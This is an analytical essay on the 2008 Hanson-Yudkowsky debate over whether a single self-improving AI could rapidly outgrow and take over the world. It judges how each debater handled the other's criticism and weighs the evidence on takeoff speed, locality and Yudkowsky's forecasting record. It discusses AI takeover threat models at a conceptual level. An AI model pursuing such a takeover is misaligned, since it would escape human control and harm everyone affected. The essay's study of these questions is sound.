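Politeness and length are poor guides to whether someone has engaged with a critic. ICAR notes that politeness can stop people from developing an argument, because they care more about preserving the relationship. A rude reply may address an objection that a courteous one avoids. A one-line retraction can also respond to a criticism better than a long essay about something else.

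Speakers in a public debate have a few minutes to respond and an audience to win over. They may persuade people by avoiding the hardest objection, and stopping to think about it makes them look beaten.

Serious engagement can end in disagreement. Aumann's theorem rules this out only for people who start from the same assumptions, and real people often don't. Some people agree without having examined the question, and Mill called even a true opinion held this way a "dead dogma".

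### Three hard cases

A skilled debater may defend a false theory. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and cannot judge their technical claims. He suggests that the novice look at how the experts answer each other. If one expert rebuts all of her rival's evidence and the rival rebuts none of hers, she has what Goldman calls dialectical superiority. He considers this an inconclusive sign that she knows more. He distinguishes it from debating skill and warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

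Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. He expects well-prepared debaters to look better than experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. He argues that novices would need expertise themselves to use signs like Goldman's reliably. His criticism applies to the test about answering objections, because a reader who cannot follow the mathematics of growth can see that someone replied but not whether the reply answers the objection. It applies less to corrections and cruxes, since fluency does not help anyone admit a central mistake. Still, an honest and careful person with a false theory can pass all six tests for years if the decisive evidence does not yet exist.

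The opposite case is a specialist who is right but will not debate. She may have answered the objection in print years ago, which counts as engagement even if she won't repeat her answer on stage. If she has never answered it anywhere, she fails the tests, though her evidence may still be good.

A novice can then turn to other signs. Goldman lists whether other experts agree with an expert, how they appraise her (including her credentials), her interests and biases, and her track record. To show how much interests can matter, he cites a study in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He thinks track records may be the best evidence. Most people cannot tell today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can check the forecast.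 In 2008 nobody had a record of forecasting AI takeoffs.

Finally, two people may answer every point and still disagree. Suppose a believer gives some claim a 90% chance and a skeptic gives it 10%. They then find evidence that both consider twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If both respond correctly, the believer will rise to about 95% and the skeptic to about 18%, so they will still disagree strongly.

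Over dozens of objections, some of Hanson's and Yudkowsky's answers should turn out weaker than expected and others stronger, so each person's confidence should rise and fall a little. If neither ever reports such a change, they are probably just defending their positions.

### How much engagement should raise belief

A small calculation with invented figures shows how much good engagement is worth. Call a theorist sound if he understands his subject well. Suppose that 60% of sound theorists engage well with their critics, and that 30% of unsound ones do too. The odds that a theorist is sound are the chance that he is, divided by the chance that he is not. By Bayes's theorem, after good engagement

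new odds = old odds × (0.60 / 0.30) = old odds × 2.

Poor engagement multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57.

| Chance that he is sound, before | After good engagement | After poor engagement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 13% |
| 50% | 67% | 36% |
| 80% | 89% | 70% |

These changes are modest, and they concern the theorist rather than his claim. As Goldman notes, the novice still has to infer truth from expertise. Suppose sound theorists answer a hard yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and unsound ones 50% of the time. If the theorist's chance of being sound rises from 50% to 67%, the chance that his answer is right rises only from 60% to about 63%.

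A contrast between two debaters is stronger evidence. If exactly one of them is sound, each is equally likely to be that one, and one engages well while the other engages badly, the odds in favor of the better one are (0.60 × 0.70) to (0.30 × 0.40), or 3.5 to 1. That is a 78% chance that the better one is sound. This calculation treats the two performances as independent, but in practice a critic who writes vague objections also makes it harder for his opponent to answer well. If both engage equally well, the comparison gives no reason to prefer either.

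Counting each of the six tests as a separate doubling would turn even odds into 64 to 1, a probability of more than 98%. That would also be a mistake, because someone who can restate an objection accurately is more likely to answer it well, whether or not his theory is sound.

Goldman makes a similar point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, because they would agree with him even if he were wrong. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. The tests overlap only partly, so passing another one can still add something, but much less than a doubling.

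Engagement matters even less to someone who can judge the arguments directly, because they don't need to infer the quality of a reply from its author's conduct. An informed observer in 2008 could check the calculus in "Moore's Researchers" himself, but he had to take Hanson's word for what Hanson had learned from years of writing AI software. Even if the full doubling applied to a claim itself, it would raise a 1% chance only to about 2%, far too little to close the gap between the two figures Hanson gave in "Setting the Stage".

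## How each man handled the other's criticism

Hanson and Yudkowsky both took each other's criticism seriously. They corrected small errors quickly and kept working on the objections for years. But each continued to misdescribe the other's view after being corrected, and each left at least one important objection unanswered.

### Why the disagreement embarrassed them

At Jane Street in 2011, Yudkowsky told the audience it was "really quite embarrassing" that he and Hanson still disagreed. He was thinking of Aumann's theorem, which covers two people who start with the same probabilities and revise them correctly in light of evidence. If their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end, then those probabilities must be equal. This holds even if the two have seen different evidence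 and never show it to each other.

A careful person's opinion is itself evidence. If a friend who judges the weather well thinks rain is unlikely, she has probably seen something you haven't, so you should lower your own estimate. If you lower it only a little, she learns that you have strong reasons to expect rain, and she should raise hers. You both have to keep revising as long as you both know your estimates differ.

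Hanson and a fellow economist had applied the theorem to everyday arguments. People usually think their disagreements are honest, meaning that each person respects the other's abilities and believes the other is stating his best estimate of the truth. If the theorem's assumptions hold, an honest disagreement cannot last.

On 10 December, in "The Mechanics of Disagreement", Yudkowsky worked through an example with a fair coin. You have evidence that favors heads by 4 to 1, so you say the chance of heads is 80%. Someone with separate evidence hears this and says 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. If he has counted your evidence in full, his own must favor tails by 12 to 1, because 4 × 1/12 = 1/3, and you should accept his 25%. But if he trusts you less than you trust yourself and counts your evidence as only 2 to 1, his own favors tails by only 6 to 1.

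Yudkowsky wrote that if you thought this discount unfair, you might put heads at 57%. That does not fit his ratios. The final odds he gives, 2:6, come to 25%, and counting your evidence at its full strength gives 4:6, or 40%. The figure of 57% belongs to a case he did not describe, in which the other person ignored your evidence altogether:

| How he counted your 4:1 evidence | His own evidence, heads to tails | Your final odds | Chance of heads |
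|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 1:12 | 4:12 | 25% |
| As 2:1 | 1:6 | 4:6 | 40% |
| Not at all | 1:3 | 4:3 | 57% |

Your answer therefore depends heavily on how far you think the other person has already taken into account what you know. Hanson and Yudkowsky each doubted whether the other had done this. On 19 November Yudkowsky told Hanson that Hanson seemed to think he knew what Yudkowsky would say next, and was wrong. In another thread, Hanson argued that people reason with many kinds of abstraction. Yudkowsky answered by repeating the contrast between analogy and causal models that Hanson wanted to replace, and Hanson asked, "have I completely failed to communicate here?" The next day Yudkowsky devoted a post to this complaint, writing that two people who keep disagreeing should expect to have communicated less than they thought.

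In the post about the coin, Yudkowsky also listed three excuses for continuing to disagree: the other person's arguments are clearly wrong, he clearly hasn't considered yours, or he clearly trusts himself too much. He warned that creationists use all three against scientists. Hanson pointed out that your opponent may be applying the same list to you. If you believed your opponent would disagree only when he clearly saw one of these faults in you, his disagreement would be a reason to give way.

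### Quick corrections and a slow start

The debate began with short, direct exchanges. In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson (2008) compared a self-improving AI with Engelbart's team. Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart differed from the two earlier cases in which something really had taken over the world, and said he did not mean farming or industry. Hanson replied with only a link to his June post on past transitions.

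The exchange went better the next day. Hanson listed factors that widen or narrow a winner's lead and offered the list as a guide to when an innovation might be "unfriendly". Yudkowsky objected that he used "unfriendly" to describe an AI's goals, not its strength, since a very powerful AI might leave everyone alone. He wondered whether Hanson knew his positions at all. Hanson apologized, reworded the sentence and added many of the factors Yudkowsky suggested.

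Hanson wrote that he was not sure he understood "recursivity", Yudkowsky's name for how quickly a competitor's output feeds its next round of work. Recursivity was central to the case for foom, yet Yudkowsky took more than a week to explain it in full.

Meanwhile Hanson kept asking Yudkowsky for his main argument. On 18 November he wrote that it was nearly time for Yudkowsky to reveal the analysis behind his forecast, and elsewhere he asked for the best available presentation of it to criticize. On 19 November he wrote a summary himself. He called his 29 November post "yet another reminder" that he was waiting, and he asked again the next day. Yudkowsky did not define his claim until 1 December.

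Yudkowsky had spent much of his time on the history of life. In his 19 November post on the first molecules that copied themselves, he explained that he and Hanson might resolve disagreements about the past more easily than those about the future. Hanson found nothing important in the post to dispute. He added that after twenty-one years of marriage he knew better than to pick fights about tone or emphasis.

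Yudkowsky's plan was reasonable, since the two men did disagree about what to conclude from farming and the rise of humans. He also did not want to present his conclusion before Hanson had absorbed the premises. But Hanson had pointed out on 23 June that the theory did not yet cover how unequally the gains from a transition would be shared. Yudkowsky took up this question, known as locality, at length only in late November and early December. He was mostly to blame for the delay, and by then both men were running short of time and patience.

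Hanson's requests had an effect. On 18 November Yudkowsky complimented him on thinking to check the theory against growth rates, and three days later he called Hanson's attempt to draw testable predictions from it "virtuous". He then explained why those predictions did not follow, so he conceded little. But on 5 December he published "Moore's Researchers", a mathematical model of the kind he had said it never occurred to him to build. On 11 December he listed his positions without arguing for them, although he wrote that this went strongly against his inclinations.

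### Restating the other side

Hanson tried three times to summarize Yudkowsky's argument. On 19 November he asked whether his version was close enough to be worth answering, and invited a better one. Yudkowsky replied with his own version, which was hard to follow, and apologized for having been in a hurry. Hanson's second summary, on 30 November, was fuller and included Yudkowsky's reason for wanting to build a Friendly AI first. Hanson said he agreed with that step if the earlier ones were true. In his third summary, on 7 December, he wrote that Yudkowsky expected one AI to grow "within a few weeks" from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky quoted the sentence the next day and complained only that a week is longer for a computer than it sounds to a human.

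On 9 December Hanson published "Two Visions Of Heritage", which caricatured Yudkowsky's view. He described a small team of geniuses who build "a God to rule us all", which loves whatever they tell it to love and may erase everything else humanity has made. He compared the result to the biblical flood. He presented his own view as a dry account of people shaped by impersonal competition. Yudkowsky answered that the post did not represent his views "even poorly".

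The worst error concerned the AI's values. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the programmers would have the AI work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew much more and had reflected much more. The AI would then act on whatever had the most coherent support, not on the programmers' own ideals. Yudkowsky had reminded Hanson of this on 29 November, ten days before the post appeared.

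Hanson offered to correct any errors that Yudkowsky pointed out. When Yudkowsky explained the proposal again on 11 December, Hanson replied that choosing such a procedure is still a choice, and that people who had no part in it might object to living under the result, however fair the designers believed the procedure to be. This is a good objection to what Yudkowsky proposed, and Hanson could have made it two days earlier without the portrait.

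Yudkowsky restated Hanson's view less often and less accurately. On 8 December he gave the wrong doubling time for Hanson's future economy and said the workers in it were no faster than humans. Hanson corrected both mistakes. Yudkowsky changed the first, but the claim about speed remains in the ebook. In June 2012 he wrote that Hanson thought a future of competing AIs living near subsistence was both inevitable and how things should be. Hanson had told him in December 2008 that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be.

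### The charge of war

The angriest exchange began on 29 November with "Total Tech Wars", Hanson's warning that talk of a winner-take-all race could start one. Yudkowsky said he would never have used a phrase as inflammatory as the title, and challenged Hanson to find anything like it in his writings. To him, "winner-take-all" described how a technology works and did not imply that anyone would fight.

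Hanson replied that announcing an AI that will take over the world sounds like declaring total war on everyone else. Yudkowsky checked this against Hanson's definition, under which a side in a total war never cooperates with its enemy and puts all its resources into the fight. He pointed out that he cooperated with the rest of the world whenever he shopped at a supermarket. Hanson said he was sorry if his language had offended, but that he did not much care which English words fit best. On 7 December he said that most people would see the plan as "an act of war" if they thought it could succeed.

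Yudkowsky won the argument about the definition, but Hanson's practical worry is still reasonable. A government that took such a project seriously might attack it, whatever its builders intended.

During this exchange Yudkowsky asked Hanson for a "line of retreat", a plan for what he would do if the claim he disliked turned out to be true. Someone who cannot imagine living with a conclusion will find it hard to judge the evidence fairly. Hanson first said that in a total war he would fight for himself or for those who shared his values, which Yudkowsky thought only restated the fear. Hanson then answered clearly that, given Yudkowsky's assumptions, he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition. Fear of the conclusion was therefore not obviously what kept him from accepting the premises.

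In one of his long comments, Yudkowsky wrote that if Hanson did not answer every line, readers should not assume he had no answer, because nobody should win an argument by exhausting the other person.

On 15 December Yudkowsky asked what Hanson would do if someone handed him unlimited power. Hanson said he would think very carefully and seek advice. When Yudkowsky called this an evasion, Hanson replied that preparing a full answer to such an unlikely problem would take a lot of work.

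### Guessing at motives

On 6 December, in "Is That Your True Rejection?", Yudkowsky argued that the reasons people give for rejecting an idea are often not what moved them. Some people told him they would listen if he had a PhD, but he doubted that one would change their minds. He suggested that debaters may openly ask whether an objection really comes from an intuition or a professional habit, but should leave more embarrassing explanations, such as pride, to the other person's conscience. Hanson replied that several reasons can combine in one judgment, and that expert opinion of a claim is a relevant one.

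Neither man kept to this rule for long. The next day Hanson remarked that foom would flatter "Einstein wannabes", because it makes people with deep insights so valuable. He asked what could explain Yudkowsky's confidence and passion other than some revolutionary clue that Yudkowsky was keeping to himself. On 8 December Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson's demand for tested concepts was his real objection, and suggested that Hanson's picture of Friendly AI might supply "emotional fuel" for the disagreement.

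The question about tested concepts was a good one, since Hanson did seem to hold Yudkowsky's model to a stricter standard than his own. Readers had no way to check the remarks about vanity and emotion, which also took up time when both men were running short of it. Hanson was already trying to wrap up, and Yudkowsky wrote on 8 December that he too felt "burned" and doubted they would finish.

### Objections without good answers

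On 7 December, Hanson said he thought the dispute came down to how powerful architecture is in AI and how quickly people could find new insights about it, and he asked for evidence of a dense series of such insights. Yudkowsky understood how much this mattered, and wrote that he had exhausted himself on his daily walk trying to work out how much of the AI problem reduces to a few large insights and why he believed what he did about it.

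Yudkowsky did not say what he had concluded. His post went on to discuss the slowness of neurons and the flaws in human thinking, and on 10 December Hanson took those paragraphs for the answer. Yudkowsky told him they had nothing to do with it. The next day he listed his belief that architecture is mostly a matter of deep insights, and admitted that he had hardly argued for it on the blog. This was the most serious failure to engage with criticism in the debate, because Hanson had said exactly which evidence he wanted and Yudkowsky gave him little beyond the comparison with chimpanzees.

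Hanson's summing-up was too harsh, though. In "What Core Argument?" he wrote that when he looked for the core of Yudkowsky's case there was "just not much there". But he also said in that post that he had yet to comprehend the argument from chimpanzee and human brains, so he was in a poor position to judge how much that argument contained.

Yudkowsky also gave an incomplete answer about testing. Hanson asked on 5 December why developers could not slow down as an AI approached human level and watch how its values developed. Yudkowsky answered briefly that the conditions under which a weak AI is tested differ from those it will face once it is powerful. Hanson asked to hear more, but in the list of 11 December Yudkowsky repeated that testing was not enough and referred readers to his earlier posts.

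Hanson responded directly to one of Yudkowsky's main objections, that economic models were full of humanlike black boxes. The day after Yudkowsky made this complaint, Hanson wrote a post on how economists could model AIs better. He suggested that AIs might save backups, run at different speeds, buy and sell parts of minds, or open their minds for inspection to show that they were honest. Yudkowsky said this still left out bigger brains and better designs. Hanson answered that these were improvements to the parts, and that the two of them had been debating all along how easily anyone could make such improvements. His answer correctly identified the point in dispute but did not settle it.

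Hanson handled criticism of his views on property less well. In "Two Visions Of Heritage" he wrote that future people would not enforce laws that gave most income to a few "ancients", survivors from our own time, but would enforce more limited rights that left the ancients enough to live on. Yudkowsky asked him to describe how a poor majority of AIs would reject the old legal system and what they would replace it with. This was a weak point in Hanson's position, because AIs able to cancel large claims might be able to cancel small ones too. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about it, but no such post appears in the rest of the debate.

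### The rematch in 2011

The Jane Street debate lasted about ninety minutes, with each man speaking for roughly five minutes before they questioned each other and took audience questions. Yudkowsky described the typical foom as "a brain in a box in a basement" and called Hanson the strongest critic of the idea by about an order of magnitude. Hanson began by granting that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody should work on the problem.

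Drawing on wide reading in cognitive science, Yudkowsky now guessed that people needed about ten more insights as big as Judea Pearl's work on causality before they could build an AI. He was sure it was more than one and fewer than a thousand, but he admitted that this was largely intuition. The guess only partly answered Hanson, who wanted to know how many insights would give one project a huge lead over the others. Yudkowsky said one or two might be enough for that.

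He also accused Hanson of switching between two claims: that no machine could be so much better than a human brain, and that many teams would build such machines at about the same time. The complaint was partly fair. Hanson accepted that machines would become far more capable, but he often answered questions about what was possible with arguments about who would get there first. An audience member then got both men to agree that, all else equal, a faster climb past human level makes a local takeoff more likely. Hanson added that the project's speed matters only relative to how fast its rivals improve and share.

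Both men made concessions. Hanson described a case that fit Yudkowsky's fears. If computers are already cheap by the time someone learns to model brain cells well enough, the first team to succeed could suddenly run many fast ems. He thought this fairly unlikely. He had granted something similar in November 2008, in a post that quoted Shulman's arguments about ems. Yudkowsky brought up Shulman's suggestion that a firm whose ems ran 10% faster would capture the whole market. He then cited a study that counted against it, which found that some factories are five times as productive as others and that the worse ones take ten years to go out of business. He conceded that a small lead would not be enough in real markets.

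Hanson avoided one good question from Yudkowsky, who asked whether chimpanzees would make good scientists if people could domesticate them. Hanson replied that laboratories have many jobs that need little intelligence. He gave a better answer in a post on 3 July, where he wrote that people with low IQs also cannot do science at the highest level, and that there is no reason to think their brains lack some special piece of architecture.

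Hanson engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments best in that post. He listed six reasons that Yudkowsky had given for expecting powerful insights, answered each one, and added five reasons of his own for doubting such insights. For example, Yudkowsky had pointed out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which might mean that intelligence has a common cause. Hanson replied that people who are clever in one way may simply tend to have children with people who are clever in another. Yudkowsky had also pointed to human errors in reasoning, and Hanson answered that any mind must give up some accuracy to work faster and use fewer resources.

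### What Yudkowsky and MIRI did with the criticism

Hanson complained in 2008 that accounts of a hard takeoff were vague compared with ordinary work on growth. Yudkowsky made a serious attempt to fix this in his 2013 report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", which used the language of economics. He asked what return an AI gets when it reinvests its mental work in faster hardware or better algorithms, and proposed that each side write down possible curves for this return and say which ones history rules out. He turned Hanson's objection into a research question but did not settle it, because he still could not say which curve was right.

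MIRI published Yudkowsky's report in the same volume as the debate. In October of that year, Haggstrom (2013) described the book as 730 pages long, most of them devoted to the debate. It contains dozens of pages by Hanson, MIRI's leading critic, including his account of the Jane Street vote and his 2013 post rejecting Yudkowsky's description of him. MIRI would not have included these if it wanted to hide the criticism. But it also chose which comments to reprint, and it put an analysis by Kaj Sotala and then Yudkowsky's report at the end, after Hanson's last contribution. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, had asked Sotala for the analysis in 2012.

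Hanson and Yudkowsky continued the argument after the book appeared. In 2014 Hanson responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a post called "I Still Don't Get Foom", and in 2017 both men wrote about what a Go-playing program showed. Hanson's arguments improved more than his summaries of Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky had said in December 2008 that a two-year foom would serve his case equally well, but in 2011 Hanson still described the scenario as a takeover within weeks, and in 2013 as one over a weekend.

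### A friendly critic, and who was missing

Hanson was in some ways an easy critic for Yudkowsky to answer. They wrote on the same blog and shared many unusual views, including the hope that cryonics would work. Hanson accepted that machine intelligence would transform the world and that Yudkowsky's research was worth doing, so Yudkowsky rarely had to defend either claim.

Hanson was friendly, but he found the weakest point in Yudkowsky's argument and asked about it repeatedly. His goodwill probably helped, since a less friendly critic might have given up in November, before Yudkowsky had stated his claim.

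The absence of working AI researchers was a more serious problem. Hanson had been one, but a long time ago. At Jane Street he said most senior researchers thought foom very unlikely, and cited a panel of their professional association, the AAAI. Yudkowsky asked to see a poll and said he could name researchers who agreed with him. The two men then tried to remember who had sat on the panel.

On 7 December 2008, Yudkowsky recounted telling someone that he was "emphatically" not using neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many simple connected units, and he attacked the hope of building an AI without understanding intelligence. Hanson replied that some systems are a mass of details and that deep insights had been rare, but he did not defend neural networks. Someone who trained them for a living could have pressed Yudkowsky on whether builders must understand a mind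 before they can make one, and Hanson on why he looked to hand-entered facts for content.

There was a plan to consult another economist, Garrett Jones, but the ebook records no judgment from him. Yudkowsky first asked whether Hanson had already discussed the question with Jones, explaining that he did not cite Peter Cheeseman, an AI researcher who shared some of his views, because he had influenced Cheeseman's opinions. This was scrupulous, but Yudkowsky also said he would not necessarily trust growth economists to judge a world without humans.

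Objections from others also got little attention. On 10 December, Hanson pointed out that Jed Harris, whom he called a chip expert, disputed Yudkowsky's claim that engineers could design new chips almost as fast with old computers as with new ones. Yudkowsky's replies in the ebook address other parts of that post, but not this objection. The ebook also contains no reply to Miller's suggestion that the two men were describing different periods, although the suggestion might have removed part of the disagreement.

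### A verdict on each man

| Test | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| A competent critic, free to object | Passed | Passed, but needed AI researchers too |
| Restating the other's view | Good on takeoff, poor on Friendly AI | Poor |
| Answering the strongest objection | Partly | Partly, and least on the number of insights |
| Correcting errors | Good on details, with a real concession about ems | Good on details, with a looser time limit |
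| Naming cruxes | Very good | Good, but late |
| Effect on later work | Good in 2011, mixed after that | Very good |

Hanson engaged somewhat better than Yudkowsky in 2008. He asked for Yudkowsky's argument, tried to state it himself and identified the evidence most relevant to it. He lapsed badly when he caricatured Friendly AI, but Yudkowsky could have made the exchange more useful by starting with his main claim and arguing for it where Hanson found it weakest.

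Yudkowsky did more with the criticism afterward, when he rewrote his question in terms an economist could work with. An informed observer at the end of 2008 could not have known he would do this, and would have seen both men engage seriously but leave large gaps, with Hanson a little ahead. That is a reason to lean slightly toward Hanson, but it is too weak to settle whether one AI could outgrow the world.

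## Which side the evidence of 2008 favored

By the end of December 2008, an informed observer had good reason to think that a single AI would probably not outgrow the world, as Hanson argued, but that people should prepare for the possibility, as Yudkowsky wanted. Yudkowsky was too confident that it would happen. Hanson's estimate of less than 1% was defensible only for the narrow event he described, and it was low even for that.

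| Question | Better supported in December 2008 | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Would machine intelligence transform the world? | Both men, who agreed that it would | Strongly, if it arrived at all |
| Would programmers build it directly, or would ems come first? | Yudkowsky | Slightly |
| How fast could growth become? | Both on a great speedup, Hanson on years rather than weeks | Moderately on the speedup, weakly on the timescale |
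| Would one AI or one project keep the gains? | Hanson | Moderately |
| Should some people work on AI safety? | Yudkowsky, with Hanson's agreement | Strongly |

### Impact, route and speed

Human labor earns more than half of all income in rich countries. A machine that could do any human job and be copied in minutes would therefore change the economy enormously, even if it never became smarter than a person. Brains already do this work, so physics did not seem to rule out such a machine. In 2008 there was much less evidence about when one would be built.

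The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib in 2013, agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but doubted that one would arrive at all. He gave two reasons, both available in 2008: clever people do not seem to get cleverer as they age, even if they study intelligence for a living, and self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. One reader replied that people with high IQs have no good way to change how their brains work, whereas an AI could edit its own source code if it had access to it. The same reader agreed that self-improvement must stop somewhere, but saw no reason for it to stop near the human level. Another pointed out that engineers who had reached human-level AI through research could simply continue the research. These are good replies. Caplan gave no argument for agreeing with Hanson on locality, so on that question his post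 adds only another economist's opinion.

Neither man had much evidence about the route. Biologists had published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 nerve cells in 1986, but by 2008 nobody had turned it into a working emulation of the worm. A human brain has tens of billions. But AI researchers had also worked for half a century without coming close to general intelligence. One reader of the debate took this as a sign that human designers have no great advantage over evolution in creating minds, although they had gone from kites to spaceplanes in under a century. Another replied that evolution had worked on many-celled animals for about a billion years, so designers a million times as fast might still need most of a millennium.

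Hanson's interest in Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, was a weak point. He and Yudkowsky had argued about it in 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, in the thread *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*. Hanson cited the lesson Cyc's founder had drawn from his career, that researchers had found most of the big wins and progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc had failed all its major goals. In 2008 Hanson admitted that Cyc contained little knowledge.

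An observer could lean slightly toward programmers over ems, partly because anyone who learned enough about brains to emulate one would probably learn something useful for writing an AI. But this is a lean toward any way of building a mind without copying a brain, including the neural networks that Yudkowsky rejected.

The evidence about speed was poor on both sides. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, the statistician Häggström (2013) found Hanson's growth modes unconvincing because the series was very short and Hanson offered little explanation of why it should continue. He also thought Hanson's example of Engelbart, who built computer tools to help his team build better ones, raised a problem that Yudkowsky may not have solved. If writing takes up 2% of research time, even a perfect word processor can save at most 2% of the time. An AI's thinking might make up 90%, but once the thinking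 became very fast, the other 10% would limit further gains.

Häggström's point can be made exact. If thinking takes a share *f* of research time and becomes *s* times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

If thinking makes up 90% of research (*f* = 0.9), even infinitely fast thinking makes research only ten times as fast, so ten years of progress take one year. Fitting ten years of progress into a week requires research to run about 520 times as fast, which is possible only if thinking makes up at least 99.8% of it. Häggström allowed that an AI might also find ways to speed up the other work, and research that consists only of rewriting software might need little besides thinking. Still, a takeoff lasting a year or more needed much weaker assumptions than one lasting a week.

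### Why Hanson had the better case on locality

Specialist opinion favored Hanson, though by less than he thought. His impression was that the older AI researchers he relied on blamed AI's slow progress more on a shortage of small innovations than on slow computers. They knew how often their field had disappointed people. But few of them had studied what would happen if it succeeded, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could point to a survey on the question. The panel of AI researchers that Hanson cited in 2011 held its main meeting in February 2009, too late to count here.

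History also gave little support to the idea of a secret project that ends up ruling the world. The United States built the atomic bomb in about three years and had a monopoly for the next four, but it did not take over the world. The bomb is only a loose comparison for growth, because it cannot improve itself, but it is a closer one for secrecy. Yudkowsky thought a project could stay secure for two years, but Soviet spies were passing on details of the bomb before the first test.

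Early in the debate, Hanson allowed that small teams had sometimes gained great power suddenly, but he could not recall one that had done so by rapidly improving its own tools. But power can change hands without a burst of growth. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than two hundred men, although disease and local allies did much to bring down the empire. Such cases make a local takeover somewhat more plausible than the history of growth alone suggests.

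Readers pointed out further gaps at the time. In the comments under Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why*, one wrote that an AI might be able to improve only some parts of itself and then get stuck. A reader called Venu used Yudkowsky's own "antiprediction" to ask why, if he thought most self-modifying programs would never foom, he didn't predict that none would. Yudkowsky called this a reasonable question and referred Venu to his earlier posts. A third reader, Tim, argued that programs had been checking and rewriting code for decades, so machines would take over programming bit by bit, with no sudden start. Yudkowsky thought his example of the self-optimizing compiler had already answered this, but the example shows only that weak self-improvement stalls and gives no reason to think that strong self-improvement would begin abruptly.

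Yudkowsky's scenario also needed four things to happen. Programmers had to build a general AI before ems changed the world, and the returns on self-improvement had to hold up. The AI's rise in ability had to take less time than its project's lead over the nearest rival, and rivals had to be unable to copy or buy what it learned. The chance of all four is the product of the chance of each, given that the earlier ones have happened.

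| Average chance of each step | Chance of all four |
|---|---|
| 32% | 1% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 56% | 10% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 84% | 50% |

Yudkowsky had to give the steps an average chance of more than 84% to call the whole scenario likely, but he had offered little evidence on how hard it would be for AIs to copy from one another. Hanson's 1% follows from giving each step about one chance in three, which is skeptical but not extreme. A well-known fault of this method is that it can make almost any event look improbable if you divide the event into enough steps. The estimate also covers only one route to a takeover, so the chance of a takeover by a government with a lead in ems, which Shulman described, would have to be added.

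### Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts

An observer who could not judge these steps might have looked at how well Yudkowsky's earlier predictions were holding up. In 1996, as a teenager, he argued that if computers double in speed every two years and AIs then take over the research, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings finish in four years. In 1998 Hanson asked him, in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, what he based his estimates of very fast growth on, if not a comparison with other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky answered, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work".

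Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected more examples in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he was virtually certain that people would deliberately misuse it. In 2001 he expected his institute's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute also announced Flare, a programming language that it expected to solve problems no other language realistically could. As late as 2005, Yudkowsky seems to have thought that a very small team of brilliant people could build a general AI from his theory.

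In December 2008 neither of the two dated forecasts had strictly failed, because the nanotechnology forecast had two years left and the AI forecast ran until 2020. But 2008 was ending without anything like the AI he had described, so an observer could reasonably discount his confidence in a new forecast of the same kind.

The discount should not be too large. Yudkowsky was about twenty or younger when he made several of these predictions. He had since disowned all his work from before 2003, and in November 2008 he distanced himself from the 1996 argument. Garfinkel replies that when Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes, he discussed his slowness to see the danger of AI but not his poor forecasting. Garfinkel also calls his own examples cherry-picked and admits that he had not properly read some of the technical papers he criticizes.

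Garfinkel's account of the debate itself needs more correction. He attributes the "brain in a box in a basement" and an argument from the small size of the human genome to Yudkowsky in 2008, but both come from the 2011 debate at Jane Street. He also writes that Yudkowsky thought growth of twenty orders of magnitude in about a week was at least plausible. The number was Hanson's, and Yudkowsky rejected it except perhaps for the final stage. Garfinkel quotes this rejection in a footnote and argues that even ten orders of magnitude would be extreme. The early forecasts are therefore better evidence for a judgment about 2008 than his description of the debate.

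After a long discussion with readers, Garfinkel wrote that he should have explained how he chose his examples and either defended or dropped his claim about how far to trust Yudkowsky's estimates. He said his main point about takeoff was that the early arguments had too many gaps to justify very high confidence. As evidence, he cited people who became more sympathetic to a slow takeoff after others published arguments for it. He still thought Yudkowsky tended toward dramatic and overconfident predictions.

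Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that Garfinkel was using the wrong standard. In a new field, Ngo wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", because people without bad forecasts have mostly made no large claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was often overconfident, but he thought outsiders mainly need to know which ideas to take seriously, and that originality matters more for this than well-calibrated probabilities. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, answered that decision-makers do need the probabilities, for example when considering whether to move nearly all pandemic-prevention money to AI. Garfinkel said Ngo had confused the question of whether someone is an unusually original thinker with the question of whether his estimates deserve unusual weight.

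Ngo gives a good reason for having read Yudkowsky closely in 2008. But Ngo's argument does not help in judging how likely a local takeoff was, and Yudkowsky's habit of overconfidence matters a great deal to that judgment.

### What Yudkowsky had in his favor

Human intelligence is a real case of a new kind of optimizer overtaking everything around it. In *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky's imaginary skeptic guesses that brains might design things 50% faster than natural selection, and would need another eight billion years to catch up. The believer expects them to be about a thousand times faster. Anyone who had extended past trends would have sided with the skeptic and been badly wrong.

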